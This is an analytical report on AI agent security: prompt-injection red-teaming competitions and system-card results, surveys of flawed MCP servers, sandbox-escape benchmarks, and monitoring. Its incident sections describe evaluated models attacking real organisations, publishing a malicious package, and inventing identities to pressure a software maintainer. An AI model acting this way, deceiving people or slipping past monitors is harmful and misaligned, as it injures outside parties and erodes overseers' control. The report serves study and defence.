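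The concealment rule lowers these rates a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives its 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a company worried about irreversible payments, because the money is lost even if the agent reports the payment honestly.

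Attackers had the advantage of reading the whole conversation and knowing exactly which tool call they had to cause. But each attacker could write in only one place and couldn't continue the attack over several turns. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore reflect the models themselves more than the products built on them.

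#### Transfer between models

The researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to test whether they transferred. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) that an attacker who can crack the most robust model can probably crack any other.

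This may be partly an effect of the scenarios. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and every model may have been easy to attack in those. An attack from such a scenario would transfer well even if it wasn't especially clever. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the scenario.

One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and a single entrant contributed all 63 versions of it. This is a good reason to recruit many people, because organisers can't know in advance who will have such an idea. It also means a few entrants can have a large effect on the results.

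Capability was again a weak predictor of robustness. The correlation between attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were also more robust.

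### Why 3% can mean all the scenarios or a third of them

| | Agent Red Teaming | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacker | The user or a third party | A third party |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule | The agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, hid it |
| Scenarios in which a model failed at least once | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

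The two success rates are nearly equal by coincidence, since the competitions counted different things. A success rate also depends on which attempts are included. In the indirect-injection competition, entrants made many trial attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judging, and the success rate is 12.8% when calculated from those submissions alone.

Neither rate shows how many scenarios an attacker can beat, because that also depends on the number of attempts and how the successes are spread. Agent Red Teaming had 968 combinations of model and scenario, with an average of about 1,860 attempts each. One success in each combination would have been enough to beat them all, and 968 successes is less than 2% of the entrants' total.

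Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the later competition, or roughly 324 for each of its 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would be expected to succeed in about 80% of scenarios, or 30 of the 37. Attempts succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. A list of those 13 is more useful to a developer than the average success rate. For someone choosing between models, the most useful report would give the success rate per attempt, the share of scenarios with at least one success, and the number of attempts.

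Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model during the competition. When they re-ran the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that failed on its single attempt might likewise have succeeded on another.

### Similar attacks in unrelated jobs

The AgentBeats Security Arena, presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, produced evidence that a company can't assume it has covered everything by testing its expense, mail and purchasing agents separately. Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran the arena with the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the 22 teams built one agent to attack and another to defend. All the agents used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so better results had to come from better strategy.

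Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses the 1,433 winning attacks from 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen beforehand. About 46% fell into four rhetorical patterns, which together worked in 14 scenarios. For example, a false claim that someone had already approved the request worked on both an expense clerk and an agent that reordered industrial supplies. Six other patterns each worked mostly in one scenario, so testing by domain finds attacks that general tests would miss.

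The hidden scenarios also showed that some teams had prepared too narrowly. One team, whose attacker recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack, fell at least 13 places between the public and hidden rounds, while another that used general techniques rose at least 13. General techniques might explain some of the overlap between domains, since a team that used one method everywhere would leave the same pattern in each domain.

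About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes differing by only one word. The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds and ran on a small model, so the results are better evidence of how attacks vary than of how often they would succeed against a leading product.

### Results in developers' system cards

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two kinds of test on tool-using and coding agents. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026.

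Gray Swan ran the first test, using 1,804 attacks from its indirect-injection competitions that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

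Fable 5.1 had a rate at 15 attempts of 0.0% with ordinary tools and 0.3% in coding. Anthropic left its injection safeguards off but kept its general misuse filters on. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

The second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The "probes" are a safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. All four models used step-by-step reasoning.

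| Model | Earlier attacker, probes off | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 2.1% (18) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 2.4% (20) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.1% (5) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

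Coding attacks in the benchmark almost never worked on Fable 5.1, but Shade, a stronger attacker, beat it in most scenarios. Opus 5 fell from second best on the benchmark to worst against Shade with the probes off. With the probes on, far fewer of Shade's attempts succeeded, but it still beat every model in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. By default, its coding product, Claude Code, also uses a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, but these figures cover only the probes.

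Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reported a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts in a coding environment. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is safer than its successors, since it faced a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, for Opus 5.5, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding was 2.7% or 90.9% depending on the attacker.

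OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks come from the user, so this is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks in text that arrives through a tool.

#### A safeguard that weakened another

The results for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects a possible request for help with hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

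Those requests were the ones the classifier let through, and the attacks it flagged may have been the most dangerous. Fable 5.1's own failure rate could therefore be higher than the upper bound of about 0.1% that a random sample would give. Users get the whole system, including the older model, so for them 56.9% is the better measure of the agent without probes.

### Access, interest and outside evaluators

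Only the developer could easily have found this problem. Anthropic could switch the probes on and off and trace each response to the model that produced it. An outsider attacking the finished product would have seen the attack succeed and probably blamed Fable 5.1.

Developers also have a commercial interest in the results, and they choose which tests to run and how to describe them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a 90.9% attack success rate against one of its own models. Its claim that all Claude models are substantially more robust than other leading models calls for more caution, because Gray Swan tested Claude without injection safeguards, while Anthropic says the rival models ran through public services that may have had extra protection. This difference could have affected the size of the gap, although it would more likely have helped the rivals.

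Outside evaluators can give several companies' models the same test more credibly than any developer can in its own system card. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators also caught some recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed. Gray Swan found that some runs in its own earlier tests had used step-by-step reasoning despite being labelled as having none, and the wrong labels had already appeared in Anthropic's system cards.

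Gray Swan is not fully independent, however, because it sells testing and monitoring to the kinds of companies whose models it evaluates. Anthropic proposed the indirect-injection competition, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names from entrants and giving government institutes the full data reduce the risk of bias, but many published results still depend on one supplier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, also uses Gray Swan's attacker and competition scenarios, so a flaw in either could affect several developers' results.

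Independent tests can also be flawed. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), Fernando Irarrázaval describes inviting the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers got little feedback. It also had much more warning than an ordinary user's assistant would have. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. And when Irarrázaval fed it emails in batches, obvious attacks early in a batch made it suspicious of the rest, so he switched to a fresh context for each email.

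Gray Swan has repeated its indirect-injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It has also announced a three-week bug bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for attacks on the harnesses that companies actually use. Entrants will probably have to get past the filters and permissions that the earlier competition left out.

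## Surveys of live servers and disclosed vulnerabilities

The agents in competitions and system cards use tools that the organisers built or chose. In daily use, an agent may connect to servers that strangers wrote and nobody has tested. Security researchers study these servers either by surveying many of them for the same kinds of fault or by examining one product closely and reporting a vulnerability to its developer.

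Three surveys used different methods to study server security. Zhou and colleagues checked whether remote MCP servers require a login and how well it works. In *Exposed by Design*, Nicolás Padilla, a security researcher working alone, sent test inputs to live servers. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of servers but did not test live ones.

| | Source of the servers | Servers | Measured errors |
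|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | 7,973 live, 119 tested in depth | 54 of 379 alerts were false |
| *Exposed by Design* | Eleven sources, including code hosts, package registries and MCP directories | 640 live, 414 tested | None published |
| Zha and colleagues | GitHub and four MCP marketplaces | 10,121 sets of source code | Testers could not reproduce 26 of 150 reports |

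### Servers without a login

Zhou and colleagues sent an opening handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of the 7,973 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication.

This missing check is not always harmful. In a random selection of the open servers, the researchers found mostly tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't report how many they looked at, so their study can't establish what share of open servers endangers anyone. The total also includes duplicates. When they later examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, they removed 387 as redundant.

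Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lack OAuth, and sometimes wrongly describes them all as unauthenticated. A server can lack OAuth and still demand a secret key from each caller. About 70% of Zhou and colleagues' servers also lack OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which probably removed many with a working login. Only one of the four scans counted servers that need no credential, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

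### Logins with missing checks

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled logins. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a client program and choose any address to receive its login codes. To exploit this, an attacker would still have to persuade a user to approve a login request.

On 81 servers, a client could omit or weaken a one-time proof that ties a login code to the program that asked for it. On 72, the approval page did not show where the code would go. MCP recommends but does not require a related warning to users.

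The finding that every server had a flaw applies to a narrow group. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept those that advertised automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw. They then dropped 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and these servers were probably among the better protected.

About one in seven of their program's alerts was false, but the false alerts were concentrated in a few types of flaw. Of the 30 alerts for servers that seemed to accept a made-up client name, 18 were false, while the registration flaw produced no false alerts. The researchers checked every alert by hand, so the false ones don't inflate their counts, but anyone who runs the program without checking its alerts should expect similar errors.

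The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They therefore showed on live servers that the checks were missing, but demonstrated the full account takeover only in a controlled setting.

### Test inputs on live servers

Padilla tested 414 servers in four scans in July 2026, using a program called Corvus. It flagged 38 servers for passing a caller's input into commands or database queries, and 29 for fetching addresses that should have been off limits. Padilla has not measured how often Corvus is wrong, and advises readers to treat these counts as estimates. After reviewing the stronger findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories, of which 19 are public.

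The public cases vary in how much they demonstrate. In one, a document search tool inserted the caller's text directly into a database query, which is the SQL injection flaw described earlier. A test input returned far more data than a normal search, which is good evidence that the input had changed the query. The maintainer has released a patch.

In another, a tool fetched any web address a caller supplied. A request to an internal service that provides cloud credentials took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concludes from this that the tool could reach the service, but such a service normally answers within milliseconds, so the request may have timed out. The delay suggests that the tool tried to connect, and therefore that a check was missing, but it doesn't show that credentials could leak. The maintainer has since limited the tool to approved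 sites.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that seem to run operating-system commands for callers without credentials. The count relies largely on the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, and some of the tools may run commands in a sandbox. A single server can also offer many such tools, so fewer than 687 servers may be affected.

Tests on other people's servers need ethical limits. Padilla restricted the number of connections, left out tests that could overload a server, kept no user data and notified maintainers before publishing. Even so, a tester who calls an unfamiliar tool can't be sure the call won't change anything.

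The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Their owners may have fixed them, moved them or switched them off.

### Source code at scale

Zha and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by working on copies. Between April and July 2025 they collected code for 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their program uses language models to help find paths by which untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, and chains in which one tool prepares something that another tool on the same server uses. It produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about chains.

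These reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. In a sample of 100 servers, human testers reproduced 124 of 150 reports in a sandbox, a precision of 83%. Some of the other 26 failed only because the testers lacked an account or service the tool needed. In the 19 confirmed chains, the last tool never produced the harmful effect on its own, so testing tools one at a time would probably miss these chains.

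The sample differs too much from the full collection to justify applying the 83% to all 27,123 reports, which would give about 22,000 real flaws. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and 13% of its reports were chains, compared with 31% overall. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 30.9% of all chain reports but none of the chain reports in the sample.

The program also misses real flaws. With its filters off, it made many more false reports but found 44 more confirmed flaws in the same 100 servers. The filtered version therefore found at most 74% of the real flaws in those servers.

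Some of the confirmed flaws are debatable. For example, one terminal server has a tool that runs any command. That is the tool's purpose, so whether it is a vulnerability depends on the approvals and sandbox around it. Copies of the code aren't enough to decide this, because they don't show how many people run a server or with what settings.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A model chooses tools by their descriptions and can't see the code behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two for 17,030 tools from Python servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Their program gathers the code behind each tool and asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, in a separate prompt, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, a third prompt is used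 to decide.

The wording of the questions made a big difference. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the first question alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false.

The full method flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions. They came from 775 of the 2,214 servers. In the hand check, 8 of 200 flagged tools were fine and 5 of 200 unflagged tools had a mismatch. Shi and colleagues calculate from this that the program finds 97% of mismatches, but their sample was half flagged and half unflagged, while in the full set unflagged tools are about eight times as common. Scaling the two error rates to the full set gives

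(0.96 × 1,907) / (0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123) ≈ 0.83

so the program probably finds about 83% of mismatches, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions have one.

Many of these are documentation errors. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but returned exchange rates. About 35% of the flagged tools were described as doing something that their code doesn't do, and about a quarter had side effects that their descriptions left out. The second group includes more worrying cases, such as a tool that was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another tool was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order on an exchange, but placed it without asking. Shi and colleagues show that the mismatch between description and code misleads the model, but they did not look for users who had lost data or money.

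### Destructive tools without approval

Annotations, the labels that indicate to a client whether a tool is safe, can also be missing or false. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry and looked for tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run commands. They estimate that 70% of these destructive tools have neither a server-side confirmation step nor a label marking them as destructive.

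The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%. The researchers listed every tool in 40 repositories, and their search program missed 83% of the destructive ones, so the estimate depends heavily on those 40 repositories. The classification seems more reliable. Language models did most of it, and two people agreed with them on the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools.

MCP treats unlabelled tools as destructive by default, so a missing label is not a false label. However, few clients act on that default. Yao and colleagues paired the tools their program had found with 25 popular open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairings, the default settings required no human approval before the destructive action.

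If every application asked the user about each tool not labelled safe, this share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools that are labelled safe and have no confirmation step of their own. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when the researchers include tools their program missed. Users would also see many more questions. Among tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairings that trigger a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

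How often safety annotations are missing also depends on which servers researchers sample. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that servers omitted them 17.3 percentage points more often in a random draw than in a curated set. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools from live registry servers and found annotations in wide use, but they counted only what servers declared, not how many of the annotations were accurate.

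### Four disclosed vulnerabilities

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own mail and files. The boundary between outside content and the model failed, so an email from a stranger could lead Copilot to disclose data from the user's account without the user clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs found the flaw and contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and that Microsoft finished the patch that May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Labs's principle that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

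INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers, so customers had no update to install or inspect.

In the second case, the boundary between harness and server failed at an MCP server for customer records. Its operator intended it for internal use but left out authentication. Zhou and colleagues found that anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. They reported the flaw to the operator, and it was assigned CVE-2025-61510. This is the clearest harm in any of the surveys because strangers could read real personal data, though the researchers don't report that anyone else took it.

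Zhou and colleagues also found the registration flaw in a server that lets AI coding tools read an application's error reports (CVE-2026-26390). This server had a login, but its authorization system would send login codes to an address that a stranger had registered. An attacker who persuaded a user to approve the request could have taken over that user's session. Zhou and colleagues don't name either product or describe the fixes.

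In the fourth case, the environment boundary failed. Zha and colleagues confirmed in a sandbox that a widely used MCP server for browser automation could send a file from the user's machine to a web page that an attacker controlled. The vendor first ruled the report outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, it fixed the flaw by changing how the server handles file uploads. If the vendor had kept to its first ruling, the flaw might never have appeared in any count of vulnerabilities.

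### Why the counts don't give a rate of harm

Surveys cover only publicly accessible servers. Padilla's scans can't reach servers that run on employees' own machines, which Padilla suspects may be the majority. Scans also miss servers inside company networks. These servers may hold more valuable data than public demonstrations, but fewer people can reach them, so the public figures could be too high or too low for a typical office.

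The number of disclosed vulnerabilities depends on how many people are looking for them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 publicly disclosed MCP vulnerabilities up to February 2026, without claiming to be complete. Padilla alone then filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks, an increase that reflects more searching rather than a matching rise in danger. A product with no disclosed vulnerabilities may be secure, or researchers may not have examined it yet.

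None of these studies includes the number of times people used the agents or the number of those uses that ended badly, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often agents come to harm through these weaknesses. Yao and colleagues, for example, give every pairing of tool and application the same weight in their sample design, however many people use the application. MCPGuard's tests, in which 32 public servers accepted malformed addresses, have the same limitation.

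Of the four disclosures, only EchoLeak came with a statement about whether attackers had used the flaw. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check the statement without its logs.

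## Code sandboxes and test environments

Permission systems such as Progent check each tool call, but one call to the office assistant's code executor can start a program that opens files and network connections without making further tool calls. The company therefore also needs a sandbox to limit what the program can do while it runs.

### What the boundary consists of

To plot the sales figures, a program needs the data, some plotting software and a folder for the finished chart. A good sandbox denies it everything else:

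| Limit | What it controls | What the chart requires | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Which other programs the code can see or control | Only its own program | The code stops a program outside the sandbox |
| File system | Which files the code can read or change | One folder | The code reads a marker file that the tester placed elsewhere |
| Network | Which machines the code can contact | None | A server that the tester runs outside receives a connection |
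| Credentials | Which passwords, keys and tokens the code can use | None | The code finds a key that works |

A gap in one limit can let a program bypass another. Suppose the sandbox allows connections to the company's mail server, and someone has left the mail password in the working folder. A program could then send mail without using the mail tool, so the harness could not block mail to outside addresses.

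Developers often build sandboxes from containers. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or an overly permissive setting can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which usually has fewer places to attack than a shared kernel. Containers start faster and use less memory, so many developers accept the weaker isolation.

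Neither kind of isolation blocks network access by itself. Developers configure that access separately, so a well-isolated virtual machine can have an open connection to the internet.

A company might say in a policy, a configuration file or the agent's prompt that the sandbox has no internet access. This can be wrong if a setting applies to a different machine or a later change reverses it. To check, a tester has to start the sandbox exactly as the agent will use it and try to connect to an outside server. A failed connection shows only that the route the tester tried did not work at the time of the test.

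### Measuring escapes safely

Testing whether a model can break out of a sandbox is risky because a successful attempt could release the agent onto real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to avoid this problem. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's nested sandbox, in which the agent works inside a container that runs inside a hardened virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. The researchers put a secret text, called a flag, in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that returns the flag must have left the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine.

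This gives a simple rule for reaching a verdict without a judge. The safety of the test still depends on the outer layer, which may have undiscovered vulnerabilities even if none are known.

The benchmark has 18 scenarios, ranging from simple configuration mistakes to flaws that take several steps to exploit. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the public version contains only scenarios based on known classes of vulnerability. AISI keeps a private test set for its own evaluations, citing security and the integrity of the results. Publishing everything could put the answers in later models' training data, which is also a risk for AgentRedBench.

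The leading models often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes when the researchers told them to try. The largest models also solved some intermediate scenarios, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public. These results date from March 2026, and later models probably perform better.

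Success rates also rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the computing budget. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might succeed more often.

The researchers planted the vulnerabilities and asked the models to find them, so the benchmark measures what models can do to a faulty sandbox. It doesn't estimate how often they would escape from a well-configured one, or whether they would try without being asked. During the benchmark's development, a model found a way out that the designers had not intended. This is relevant to ordinary users because even specialists building a sandbox to study escapes had left a gap.

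### The internet access that Anthropic thought was closed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

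All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic adds to its released products.

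The three incidents involved three models, and they responded differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It reached a company's database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and continued in all four runs |
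| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran | It considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Each model had a different exercise and encountered different evidence, so this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best but said it would need more tests to be confident of a trend.

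Later experiments supported that caution. When Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its original run, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often models misbehave, because it mixes runs in which a model reached a real target with runs in which it never had a reason to look for one.

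The original search also missed some runs. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for outside investigators, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but the search relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the conduct of others.

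The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for roughly three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Counting from the January incident, the delay was about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

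OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website because someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular also ran the environment in an incident that Meta disclosed. These cases affected three developers but all involved the same evaluator, so they are weak evidence that many other evaluators make the same mistake.

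### The internet access that AISI left open

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

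AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems with virtual machines, and no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The harm could have come through a connection the agents had permission to use.

The results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
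| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so they don't show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

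AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outside people and systems. It says it was not clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

### Which check fits which failure

As ComplexDiscovery points out, leaving a sandbox and acting outside the scope of a task are different problems. The Anthropic cases add another possibility, a boundary that everyone believed in and nobody had built:

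| Failure | Case | Check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary declared but absent | Anthropic's runs at Irregular | Try every network path from inside the environment before the run |
| A boundary never stated | AISI's exercise | Read the prompt for missing limits, and confirm that the task has a solution within them |
| A boundary overcome | OpenAI's July incident | Have the model try to escape beforehand, under supervision |

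The Anthropic runs belong partly in the second row as well, because their prompts never stated which systems were in scope.

**Network paths.** Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service must stay outside the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluators to verify these restrictions before every evaluation. The check has to cover indirect routes, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. A check of only the direct connection might have passed.

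Anthropic recommends listing the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in every prompt. It also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the connection works, but if the claim is false, a model that finds a working connection has some reason to conclude that the connection is simulated.

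Instructions are still a weak boundary. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A clear limit at the start of a task might work better than one added after the model has started to go wrong, but some of these runs lasted over 30 hours, which gives a model a lot of time to drift from its first instructions.

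**Solvable tasks.** Evaluators should confirm that a model can complete the challenge by the intended route. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. A person or a program could have caught the problem before the run by checking that the target was online.

**Live monitoring.** AISI's unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, the security team noticed unusual data transfers through general monitoring not designed for the exercise, and stopped every run within an hour. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

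A monitor's reliability depends partly on what it examines. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions during a run caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A rule that checks each connection against a list of permitted addresses isn't affected by the model's reasoning, although it may miss harm done through a permitted address.

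**Supervised escape attempts.** Anthropic recommends having the model under test examine the sandbox and then try to break out of it, because checking the settings won't reveal unknown flaws. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should stop and report if it escapes.

A few trial runs may not reveal that a model can escape. If a model escapes in one run in a thousand, and the runs are independent, ten trial runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999^10), but an evaluation with 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of at least one escape. This supports Anthropic's advice to test at length when an evaluation will run thousands of times.

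After the incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal tests for escapes. Models had used various configuration mistakes, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox. The search found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside resources. Together with the SandboxEscapeBench results, this suggests that most companies should look for configuration mistakes before looking for unknown flaws.

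### Operations or model behaviour?

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models did what the exercise asked, with a reasonable but false belief about where they were. Irregular accepted much of the blame. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company admitted it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access.

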